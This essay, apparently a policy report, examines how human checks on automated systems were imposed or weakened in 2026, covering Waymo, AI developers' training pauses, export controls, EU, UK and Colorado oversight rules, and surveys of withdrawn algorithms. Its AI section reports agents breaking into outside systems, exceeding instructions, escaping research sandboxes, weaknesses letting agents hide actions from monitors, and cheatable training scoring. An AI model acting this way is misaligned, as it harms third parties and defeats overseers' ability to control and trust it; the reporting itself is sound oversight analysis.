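A software update doesn't always prevent a mistake from recurring. In November federal investigators began asking whether an update from late 2025 had failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations had happened after Waymo said it had made the correction.

### How long the checks lasted

| Case | Who acted | What stopped | How long it lasted | What was needed to lift it |
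|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, October 2023 | California DMV | All driverless cars in the state | Still in force when GM gave up 14 months later | Proof that Cruise had corrected the faults |
| China, late 2024 | Chinese regulators | New permits | Several months | No published test |
| China, April 2026 | Chinese regulators, according to unnamed sources | New permits nationwide, and Baidu's service in Wuhan | About three months | An industry review, with no published findings |
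| Waymo, May 2026 | Waymo | Freeway rides | Ten weeks | Waymo's own judgment that its update worked |
| Waymo, November 2026 | California DMV | Driverless cars on the state's freeways | Apparently still in force in early December | Evidence that satisfies the DMV |

The check on Cruise lasted longest, but Cruise carried no passengers during that time, so it never had to compete under the check. The public still had other robotaxis, and Waymo now runs more than 1,000 in Los Angeles alone. The state therefore kept a human check on one company's cars while the number of cars without one grew, and nobody outside GM had much reason to demand Cruise's return.

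The strong version of the competition argument predicts that governments can restore checks but soon lift them, and China's freezes come close to fitting that prediction. They don't prove it, since the 2026 freeze may have ended because the review found the cars safe. Both countries also faced pressure from below, over jobs as well as safety. Taxi drivers' fears for their work prompted the first Chinese freeze. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* (2026) reports that the Teamsters, a union that represents many drivers, want California to revoke Waymo's license. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, wants new state rules for large events and emergencies.

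The November ban on Waymo is only a few weeks old, but it is the best test so far because Waymo still has customers to lose. Without freeways, its trips may be longer and cost more than trips with Uber or Lyft, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). Waymo also competes with Tesla and Amazon's Zoox. It has a strong reason to get the DMV's order lifted because the order binds only Waymo, unlike Europe's rules on account closures, which bind every platform equally.

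California's DMV must lift a restriction once it is satisfied that the company has addressed the problem, so lifting a suspension after good evidence is how the check is designed to work. Permit power is much faster than Europe's platform work directive but less lasting, since the directive requires a person to decide on account closures however accurate the software becomes. If Waymo proves that its cars can recognize a construction zone, California will have to let them back onto the freeway without a driver, even if the Teamsters still want one.

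## AI developers after the agent incidents of 2026

California could order Waymo off its freeways because driverless cars need a permit there. American law doesn't require a permit to train or release an AI model. So when AI agents broke into other organizations' computers in the summer of 2026, the companies that made them decided what to stop and for how long. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, halted some of its training twice. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, paused some of its training and testing. As far as anyone has reported, no authority ordered either company to do so.

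### What the companies stopped

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had entered real computer systems without authorization. Five days later the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking so that evaluators could measure their abilities. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack.

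OpenAI first stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It also halted reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI announced both measures on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which mentions "great cost and delays" to its research. Its largest planned training run was still on hold at that point. It restarted on 28 August, after new safety and security requirements took effect, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Some smaller experimental runs were still waiting on 1 September.

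Anthropic paused outside evaluations of its unreleased models' hacking skills and briefly paused its own. It also paused its riskier training environments (the simulated tasks in which a model practices) for several weeks. The evaluations and most of the training had resumed by 31 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Some environments still needed a manual review, and others were waiting for better monitoring software. In April, before the summer's incidents, Anthropic had frozen changes to its training environments for about a month because it was building them faster than it could vet them. It found problems in more than 10% of them.

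OpenAI's second pause came less than a month after the big run restarted. In September one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. On 25 September the company disclosed that its agents had also gone beyond their instructions over the summer while searching federal government websites. Hours later it said it had paused training of its latest models, as Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. OpenAI said it expected to have to pause again as AI develops. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which means the pause started on 20 September, five days before it was made public.

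On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorized to do. Four weeks earlier OpenAI had called the original Astra its most aligned model to date, partly because it kept to such limits much better than its predecessor.

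Before OpenAI restarted its training on 1 October, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, and some succeeded. They found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and reached the internet. The company says it fixed the flaws and found no easy way out that agents could have hidden from its monitors. It announced the restart only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, had reported other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups that it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

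### How people check the agents now

No authority imposed the pauses, so they were not reversals, but they put people back in charge of one decision, whether a training run should resume. European trading rules similarly require a person to authorize an algorithm but not its individual trades. An agent in training takes far too many steps for anyone to approve each one.

Once training is under way, OpenAI relies on software that monitors the models' activity and passes anything worrying to more capable automated investigators. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

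This rule requires staff to stop if they are unsure, which Knight Capital's staff were not required to do. But OpenAI allows itself up to 30 minutes to issue the alert, so an hour could pass between the first sign of trouble and the pause, which is longer than Knight's whole failure lasted.

Anthropic's new software acts faster and involves people less. When it detects an agent trying to escape from a test environment, it blocks the action, ends the task and then alerts a person. This is closer to an automatic limit than a human check, though the alert lets someone investigate afterwards.

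Anthropic also describes how its reviewers fell behind. A person had to rule on every training environment that the software flagged. By the spring, faulty environments, such as those with scoring that a model could cheat, were appearing faster than the company could remove or repair them. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training too long. The company is now making warnings harder to dismiss. It also acknowledged in September that its checks before release had given no warning of misbehavior this severe.

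OpenAI expects AI models to soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models. That may be the only way to keep up. It would also take the companies further in the direction Kulveit and colleagues fear, since people would rely on one AI system to tell them when to stop another.

### The order of 12 June

The clearest case of a government stopping an AI company in 2026 came a month before the Hugging Face attack and had a different purpose. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to its two most advanced lines of models, Mythos and Fable. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that the requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and calls the step unprecedented.

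Anthropic switched both models off for every customer to be sure of complying, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported a day after the letter. The department later allowed release to some trusted partners and ended the order on 30 June, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert (2026). The order had lasted 18 days. The government had not published it when lawyers discussed it in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), so outsiders had little information for judging the reasons for it.

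This resembles California's permit power in speed, but the license only controlled who could use the models. It didn't restore a human check, because it gave nobody the job of approving or stopping an agent's actions.

The US government cited national security for the order, which blocked foreign access to the models. Foreign rivalry probably contributed to this restraint, the most drastic of the year, although people in this debate usually treat it as a reason for governments not to restrain their own companies. The order applied only to Anthropic, however, and its American competitors could still sell their models to everyone.

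### The White House accord

On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. It commits them to internal controls and independent audits, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The accord has no legal force. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) says Trump has encouraged "self-policing" in the industry.

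The accord gained some deadlines on 3 December, when officials met the companies. By 31 December each company is to hire an outside auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce how it will keep its models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor could find that a company's monitoring doesn't work, but nothing reported about the accord would let the auditor stop a model.

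It is not always clear what companies chose to do and what the government required, even when officials call a company's actions voluntary. When OpenAI delayed Astra in August, a White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes approval before release as in effect the administration's "current approach", although no law requires it. Anthropic lost two products within a day in June, which gives other companies good reason to ask the government before they release anything.

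### Binding powers, used and unused

On 30 September Reuters reported that a US Federal Trade Commission official had confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. An inquiry can lead to an enforcement case, but it doesn't stop anything while it runs. The Dutch investigation of Uber took more than five years to produce a fine.

Since 2 August, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to restrict the sale of a general-purpose AI model or have it withdrawn from the EU market. The EU has postponed the Act's duties on high-risk systems, but not this power. As of early December, the Commission doesn't appear to have used it. It is the closest thing to a permit power that any authority holds over these companies on safety grounds. It is harder to use than California's, because the Commission has to build a case against a company that needed no permission in the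 first place.

American states have passed binding laws, most of which deal with information. California has required large developers since January 2026 to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam, in *United States*. The audits could reveal a check that exists only in name, which nobody did at Knight Capital before its router failed. But they will happen only once a year, and OpenAI's two pauses and the restarts between them took less than three months.

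Congress has not passed a law, but its drafts have become stricter. A September draft, described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), would have let the government block such models and would also have overridden state AI laws. By early December three bills would let the government block dangerous models, and none of them would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, so far a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before both internal use and release.

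The difference matters because the Hugging Face attack happened during OpenAI's own testing. A rule that applied only at release would have missed it.

The SAFE AI Act also comes closest to explicitly requiring human checks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could order a company to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight" and to limit how fast its models' abilities grow. Hashim and colleagues interpret this as allowing the center to ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

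Democrats support much of this and will control Congress from January, with at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 in the Senate (Lau, Frame et al., *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, so even if every Democrat voted in favor, they would need about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes openings for legislation because some Republicans are also worried, but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain. The outcome may depend largely on whether another incident happens first.

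### Pausing while rivals carry on

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control. Axios reported that part of the company's explanation concerned what happens if one developer pauses to put safety measures in place. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company's own policy thus included the competition argument against pausing.

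OpenAI's leaders felt the same pressure while they were pausing. At the August briefing, its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, spoke of "an incredible feeling of urgency to advance" and of preparing for the same kind of development outside the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Trump made a similar argument about China in September. According to Condon, he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China by a lot and meant to stay ahead, although he had just agreed with China's president to share information on AI dangers.

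Anthropic nevertheless paused work in August that its February policy no longer required it to stop, and OpenAI paused work twice. OpenAI's monitoring also continues after the pauses. The company estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the monitored models, which a less careful competitor could use for something else. Competition therefore does not rule out every burdensome precaution.

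The pauses were less of a sacrifice than they look, however, because they interrupted training and testing while customers could go on using the existing models. Waymo, by contrast, lost freeway rides on the day it stopped them. OpenAI and Anthropic also slowed down at about the same time, apparently without agreeing to, which limited how much ground either could lose to the other. Both had their own reasons to stop, since a company whose agents break into other people's systems risks lawsuits, angry customers and a government order, much as Knight bore the losses from its own faulty trades. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence of restraint, because a delayed release costs sales and gives rivals time to catch up.

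Leading companies have also asked for rules that would bind their competitors. Anthropic can slow its own work alone, but it says that slowing the whole field requires government and industry to coordinate. It wants a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for a field-wide slowdown as soon as possible. It probably specifies "lawful" because competitors who agree among themselves to slow down could be breaking antitrust law. Hashim and colleagues report that in December OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for standards to keep people in control.

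A company that finds it expensive to pause alone has reason to want a common rule, which fits the weak version of the competition argument. Stockbrokers likewise supported the aim of the market access rule. But a company gives up little by supporting a rule that doesn't exist yet, and AP notes that nobody knows how much oversight the AI companies would accept. Their position on the SAFE AI Act's limits on growth will be a better test.

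The pauses were also too short to show whether either company would stay paused if that meant losing its place to a competitor. OpenAI's second pause lasted 11 days, and the longest delay to its largest run lasted only weeks. No competitor is known to have overtaken OpenAI or Anthropic because of a pause.

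## Human-review rules postponed or weakened in the EU, the UK and Colorado

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic asked for rules that would bind their competitors as well as themselves. That year the European Union postponed the human oversight duties in its AI Act, Britain allowed more decisions to be made without human involvement, and Colorado replaced its AI law weeks before it was due to take effect. Nobody knew whether the European and Colorado checks would work, because no company had yet had to apply them.

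### What the AI Act requires of high-risk systems

The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, scores people for credit or keeps a medical device safe. The duty falls first on the provider, the company that makes the system. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the organization using it to carry out.

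As well as overriding the system's output, the overseer must be able to understand its limits and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. (A halt isn't always safe, as Baidu's stopped cars in Wuhan showed.)

Article 14 doesn't require a person to review each decision. It is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as cameras that match faces in a crowd with a watch list. An organization may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But lawmakers can waive this requirement if they consider it disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match can lead to someone being detained.

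Article 14 would also cover decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR may not. The National Law Review notes that hiring software can be high-risk even when a person formally makes the final decision.

### The postponement of July 2026

The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to systems used for purposes such as hiring and credit, and a year later to systems built into regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

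Some systems will stay exempt after those dates, because the Act applies to a system already on the market only if its design later changes significantly. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same design without adding any means of oversight. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Software companies usually update their products often, so many tools may lose the exemption quickly, but vendors now have a reason to avoid significant changes to an old design.

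The lawmakers said they postponed the date because the technical standards meant to show companies how to comply were late, as were the national authorities meant to supervise them. They argued that keeping the original date could have raised costs too much.

The standards are hard to write. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes the difficulty of defining when oversight is "effective", or when an overseer understands a system well enough. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for requiring providers to enable overseers to be aware of over-reliance on the machine, because this focuses on providers and doesn't deal adequately with design and context as causes. But if drafting had been the main problem, lawmakers could have rewritten Article 14, which covers human oversight. The Commission's consolidated text labels the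 passages that the amending law changed, and it labels none in that article.

Late standards don't fully explain the delay either. A company doesn't need a European standard to fit a stop button or have two people confirm a face match, yet the EU postponed those duties too. According to Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies, the Commission first proposed to start the duties once the standards were ready, and by December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, set fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around these, but the duties won't start sooner even if the standards are ready early.

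The Commission's motives were broader. When it presented the package in November 2025, it cited an "urgent need to restore Europe's competitiveness" (Agence Europe, *European Commission amends GDPR to authorise wider use of personal data*). The promised saving was €5 billion by 2029, according to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026).

Two academics, Marco Bassini and Cristiana Firullo, give the supporters' case in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Digital Omnibus*. They argue that unclear data protection rules expose European businesses to a risk their foreign competitors don't face, and they cite an estimate that the GDPR cut smaller firms' profits by about 8.5% on average. Their argument is mostly about the data companies use to develop AI. It is weaker for human oversight, because an American company selling hiring software in Europe would also have to comply with Article 14.

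Opponents see the deal Parliament and the Council reached in May as a concession to large technology companies. Naranjo and Day, writing for the civil liberties group Liberties, say it significantly weakens several safeguards "to grease the wheels for Big Tech". Most of the amending law's other concessions go to small and medium-sized companies, but the postponement helps large ones just as much.

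The evidence best supports the view that compliance costs and poor preparation were the immediate reasons for postponing or weakening the rules, and that worry about foreign rivals made governments more willing to do so. Nobody could point to a firm that had lost business because of the oversight duty, since the duty had not yet taken effect.

### The attempt to loosen Article 22

The Commission also proposed changing Article 22, under which the Dutch authority fined Uber. The change would have made clear that the exception for decisions necessary for a contract can apply even when a person could have made the decision. A platform such as Uber could then have argued that automatic account closures were necessary even though its staff already reviewed some of them. The law firm Steptoe thought the proposal would "significantly alter" Europe's approach.

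Governments resisted the change to Article 22. In February 2026 the Council of the EU circulated a compromise draft, *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that the change appeared to have been removed. In *The Digital Omnibus*, EDRi gives some of the credit to campaigners, academics and data protection authorities, though it is one of the campaigners. In June the member states' ambassadors took the wider data protection proposal off their agenda because they couldn't agree on it.

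The Council settled its position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Society for Computers and Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists several changes to the GDPR but none to automated decisions. *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, from the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv, calls the governments' retreat a step in entirely the wrong direction. The proposal on automated decisions could return, because Parliament still has to agree its own position before negotiations can start, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

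The Commission made both European proposals on the same day and argued that both would help competitiveness. Governments accepted the delay to Article 14 but have so far left out the change to Article 22. One likely reason is that Article 22 had been in force since 2018 and regulators had experience enforcing it, while Article 14 had no such record. Governments may also find it easier to postpone a rule than to change an existing right.

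### Britain: more decisions without a person

After Brexit, Britain kept the EU's version of Article 22, which allowed organizations to take solely automated decisions only under three exceptions. From 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removed that limit for most decisions, keeping it only for those that rely at least partly on special category data, such as information about someone's health, religion or ethnic origin. Kingsley Napley's *Recruitment Rewired* (2026) describes the change as a move from largely prohibiting such decisions to allowing them with safeguards.

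Organizations must still tell people about an automated decision, let them challenge it and provide a meaningful human review if they ask. The maximum fine is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq. For most decisions, review on request has replaced Britain's earlier rule, which required human approval with some exceptions. In Michigan, that kind of review reached only about one claimant in fourteen. Job applicants may use it even less, since they often don't know why they were rejected and have other applications to write.

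The Act was meant to make it easier for firms "to innovate responsibly" with personal information, according to Business News Wales' *ICO Report Highlights Safeguards for Automated Decision-Making in Hiring Process* (2026). This is an argument about cost and growth. Rivalry with other countries may have motivated it, but there is little direct evidence of that.

### What the recruitment review found

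The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, published *Recruitment rewired*, a review of automated hiring, on 31 March 2026. It talked to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 (37, according to Pannone Corporate's *Making automated decisions during recruitment*). It concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions, although most regarded the automation as decision support.

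In the usual process, software scored the applicants and a hiring manager looked at a dashboard and chose who went through. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes an employer whose software labels applicants green, amber or red. The manager is trained to review everyone, but in practice reads the green applications and some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, although a human clicked the button, while successful applicants in the same pool do get a human check.

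Another of the regulator's examples, a company with about 10,000 applications for 100 jobs, shows why. At five minutes each, one recruiter would need roughly five months to read them all. Employers told the ICO that automation had made hiring faster. A company that hires slowly may also lose good applicants to its rivals, but the time saved would be a sufficient motive on its own.

The employers volunteered, and the ICO was not auditing them. Volunteers may well be more careful than other employers, and if so, the practice would be more common than the review suggests. The regulator also cites a survey by Zinc, which sells background checks. Of the 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff surveyed, 37% said they automated rejections entirely. Neither source shows how many people were denied a job they should have got. According to the ICO's *Key findings*, the review didn't examine outcomes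 or actual cases of harm.

All of the ICO's evidence dates from before February 2026, while the stricter rule still applied. Many of the employers relied on consent or a contract to justify using applicants' data, and the ICO thinks neither is likely to be appropriate in most recruitment, so some were probably breaking that rule. In June 2025, Parliament passed the Act that loosened the rule, before anyone had established how widely employers followed it. The ICO had begun talking to employers three months earlier and published its findings nine months later.

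### Colorado: review if commercially reasonable

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that would have let people appeal unfavorable decisions in areas such as jobs, housing and lending if a high-risk AI system had been a substantial factor. The appeal would have had to allow human review if that was technically feasible. No appeal would have been required if it wasn't in the person's interest, for example because delay could endanger them. In 2025 the legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026, and the state replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect.

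The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also gives people human review when software materially influenced a decision against them, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable", as the law firm Duane Morris explains. Under the 2024 law, a company had to provide a review if it could, but under the new one it can also consider whether the review is worth the cost. A bank that could easily have someone reread a loan application might therefore refuse because it gets too many requests.

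The new law sets stricter standards for the quality of a review, which the 2024 law didn't define. The reviewer must have training, the authority to change the result and access to the main factors behind the software's output. They must look at the relevant evidence and may not simply defer to the software.

Colorado's draft rules, published in August, would narrow the cost exception. A company that refuses a review would have to prove with specific evidence that the review wasn't commercially reasonable. Factors in that judgment include the size of the harm, whether it can be undone, the company's size and the cost of one more review. If the decision denies someone a basic human need and the harm is severe and irreversible, a review would be presumed reasonable. A review would have to finish within 45 days, and the reviewer couldn't use automated decision software to do it. As of 10 November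 the state hadn't finished the rules.

### The federal government's intervention

In December 2025 President Trump directed the Justice Department, in Executive Order 14365, to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order describes AI as a race with America's adversaries and state regulation as an obstacle to winning it. In April 2026 the department joined a federal lawsuit against Colorado's 2024 law, according to Legal 500's *Automated Decisions: State Requirements And Federal Challenges* (2026).

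On 27 April the court approved an order, agreed to by both sides, that bars Colorado's attorney general from investigating or penalizing violations of either the old law or its replacement that occur during a set period. The period ends 14 days after the court rules on the plaintiff's request to block the law, which the plaintiff must make within 28 days of the adoption of the final rules. If Colorado adopts the rules on 1 January, its own deadline, the plaintiff could wait until 29 January, and the judge could then take months to rule. The law remains valid, but the attorney general may never be able to penalize a company for refusing reviews during those months.

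The order came 17 days before the replacement became law, so the federal government had strong leverage while the legislature was finishing it. But federal pressure can't be the whole explanation, because Colorado had already postponed the 2024 law before Trump signed his order. Compliance cost is the explanation with the clearest support, since the legislature made commercial reasonableness part of the duty. Foreign rivalry explains why the federal government joined in. Replacing the whole law also suggests that legislators thought it badly designed, though critics often blame a law's drafting when they object to its cost.

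### The case for narrower rules

Supporters of these changes argue that a narrow rule that companies follow protects people better than a broad one they ignore. Britain offers the best evidence for this. Under the old law, an employer who admitted that software rejected applicants was probably also admitting to an illegal practice, so it had a strong reason to say that a manager decided. Under the new law, employers can either have a person properly consider every applicant or acknowledge that the software decides and provide the safeguards. Employers that choose the second option must at least tell applicants, who then know there is an automated decision they can challenge.

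The ICO is also preparing a statutory code of practice that courts will have to take into account, though it isn't due until 2027. DLA Piper (2026) considers the recruitment report a strong signal that the ICO may take enforcement action.

The EU's amending law likewise strengthened enforcement while delaying the duties. The EU's AI Office can now inspect companies' premises, order them to explain their systems and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. These powers cover, among others, most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose AI model. When the oversight duty applies, the regulator enforcing it may be stronger than it would have been in August 2026.

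In Colorado, the draft rules would require companies to keep the time of each review and the reviewer's written reasons. A regulator could then see, for example, that someone had confirmed 200 rejections in ten minutes. The Amsterdam court had no standard for judging such quick reviews in Uber's case.

This is still a prediction, because no penalties under the new rules are known in any of the three jurisdictions. Regulators can enforce broad rules, as Uber's €825 million fine under the unamended Article 22 shows. Colorado's rule may prove harder to enforce than the one it replaced, because the attorney general will have to argue about costs company by company. Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026) notes that the EU hasn't loosened its restrictions on automated hiring as Britain has, so comparing the two over the next few years could show which kind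 of rule protects applicants better.

### Why these laws belong in the count

A list of cases in which people regained control over machines would usually omit these laws, because no system stopped and no victim won. But they show that counting laws when they pass would make restored human checks look more common than they are. In 2024 the AI Act and Colorado's law both looked like reversals, since legislatures had ordered companies to put people back into automated decisions. By the end of 2026 Colorado's law was gone without ever having applied, and the AI Act's oversight duties were still at least eleven months away.

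These cases also can't show that human review costs too much, since the European and Colorado checks were never tried. Britain's rule was in force for nearly eight years, and the ICO's evidence suggests that many employers had reduced it to a formality. That is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues predict, which is that competition and workload weaken a check before anyone repeals it.

Some laws move the other way. California's privacy regulations on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027. They let people opt out of software that replaces human judgment in areas such as jobs and housing, unless the company offers a qualifying human appeal. The state's SB 947 follows in July. The Justice Department's task force can challenge California's rules too.

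## What surveys of withdrawn systems show, and how the sample is biased

Since 2020, researchers have made at least three collections of automated systems that governments and companies stopped using. These collections show how withdrawals happen better than a few famous cases can. But they can also mislead, because nobody has a full list of the automated systems in use and the researchers had to rely on reported cases.

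### Sixty-one systems that governments stopped

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), a report from the Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University, lists 61 automated systems that government bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled, 33 of them in North America. Between February and September 2020, the team asked researchers and campaign groups for examples and searched news reports, government documents and websites by keyword. They acknowledged that the list might not be complete.

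In 31 cases the system was already in use when it stopped. Nine systems stopped after a pilot and three during development. The other 18 were bans made in advance, many of them on police use of facial recognition. (Some of those police forces may in fact have tried the technology through outside suppliers.)

A ban made in advance can't restore a human check, because automation hasn't yet removed one. Without the bans and the systems still in development, 40 cases remain, and some of those aren't reversals either, because the survey includes software that only helps people decide. Michigan's fraud findings passed from a machine back to people, but no decision did when the Los Angeles police dropped PredPol, which predicted where crimes would happen. The survey therefore contains fewer than 40 true reversals, and nobody has worked out how many fewer.

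The researchers also recorded why each system stopped.

| Factor in the decision | Systems (of 61) |
|---|---|
| Officials' doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Officials' concerns about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership problems | 6 |
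| A company withdrawing its product | 3 |
| Other | 5 |

The factors overlap, with an average of 2.4 per system, so the table can't show which one was decisive. In nine of the 19 systems counted under legal action, a city council had passed an ordinance against facial recognition or predictive policing, which leaves about ten lawsuits and formal complaints.

In half of the cases, officials doubted that the system worked. This makes the survey a poor guide to software that works well, the kind that worries Kulveit and colleagues. But it suggests that publicity isn't always needed to get a system withdrawn. Of the 31 systems already in use, 14 were stopped without any critical media coverage that the researchers recorded, even though the researchers found their cases partly through the media.

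### Forty campaigns against algorithms

*The Fall of an Algorithm* covers campaigns against algorithms used by private companies as well as governments, including campaigns that failed. Its researchers searched three databases of AI incidents, asked academics and activists for cases, and made extra searches for countries the databases covered poorly. They chose 40 campaigns from different fields with enough public sources to reconstruct what happened, and stopped adding cases when new ones taught them nothing more. Organizations had abandoned 24 of the 40 algorithms. The other 16 were still in use, including one that Jordan's government uses to decide who gets cash assistance.

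The researchers chose the cases to be varied and well documented, so 60% is not a reliable estimate of how often campaigns succeed. They also counted an algorithm as abandoned if a single user had dropped it. Dozens of American police departments bought PredPol, but it appears in the study once, as abandoned.

Owners chose to end most of the 24 systems. Oregon's human services department had spent four years on a pilot of software that predicted which children were at risk of maltreatment. It decided to stop two weeks after the Associated Press published a critical story. The story had prompted one of the state's senators to ask questions. Few owners explained their decisions publicly, and the study suggests that some may have had reasons they didn't mention, such as pressure from shareholders.

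Going to court took much longer, often years. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut the hours of home care that disabled people received under Medicaid, the public health insurance program for low-income people, and getting rid of it took three years. In a similar case in Idaho, the claimants' lawyers worked 2,000 hours and spent more than $40,000 on experts. When courts struck down these algorithms, officials had to find a replacement quickly, for example by training people to assess patients' needs. New laws that banned a type of system worked faster than lawsuits under existing law.

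Organizations withdrew consumer products faster than systems they used on people without their knowledge. When the chatbot of America's National Eating Disorders Association gave harmful advice, its users could see the advice and post it online. Residents of Pittsburgh didn't know about their city's predictive policing for more than a year, so they couldn't object to it.

A company whose algorithm harms its own customers may lose business by keeping it, so competition can favor withdrawal. But a company that sells rent-setting software to landlords has customers who profit when tenants pay more. The study cites a complaint that human leasing agents had "too much empathy" to raise rents. Those landlords were paying to remove the human check, so they had no reason to want it back.

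Organizations that abandon a system don't always bring people back, either. The eating disorders association had fired its hotline staff shortly before users exposed problems with its chatbot, and it didn't rehire them when it removed the chatbot.

A product that one city drops may also survive in others. When Palo Alto dropped PredPol, the company still had contracts with dozens of other cities, many of them undisclosed. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using the software, the company renamed itself Geolitica, and in 2023 another police technology firm, SoundThinking, acquired some of its intellectual property. A city can therefore regain control of its policing even if the number of cities using the software does not fall.

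### A newer study with two sources

Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, compared systems in a public database with projects that practitioners described to them. The database, the AIAAIC Repository, collects reports of harm and controversy from volunteers and had 2,109 entries in October 2025. Chappidi and Singh searched the recorded responses for words such as "suspension" and "withdrawal" and found 143 entries. They excluded 52, some because no AI system was involved and others because nobody had actually abandoned the system. That left 91, or about 4% of all entries.

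Many of the excluded systems had come back or continued in another form. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but kept running them in Pittsburgh. HireVue, which makes recruitment software, removed the analysis of applicants' faces and kept selling the rest of the software.

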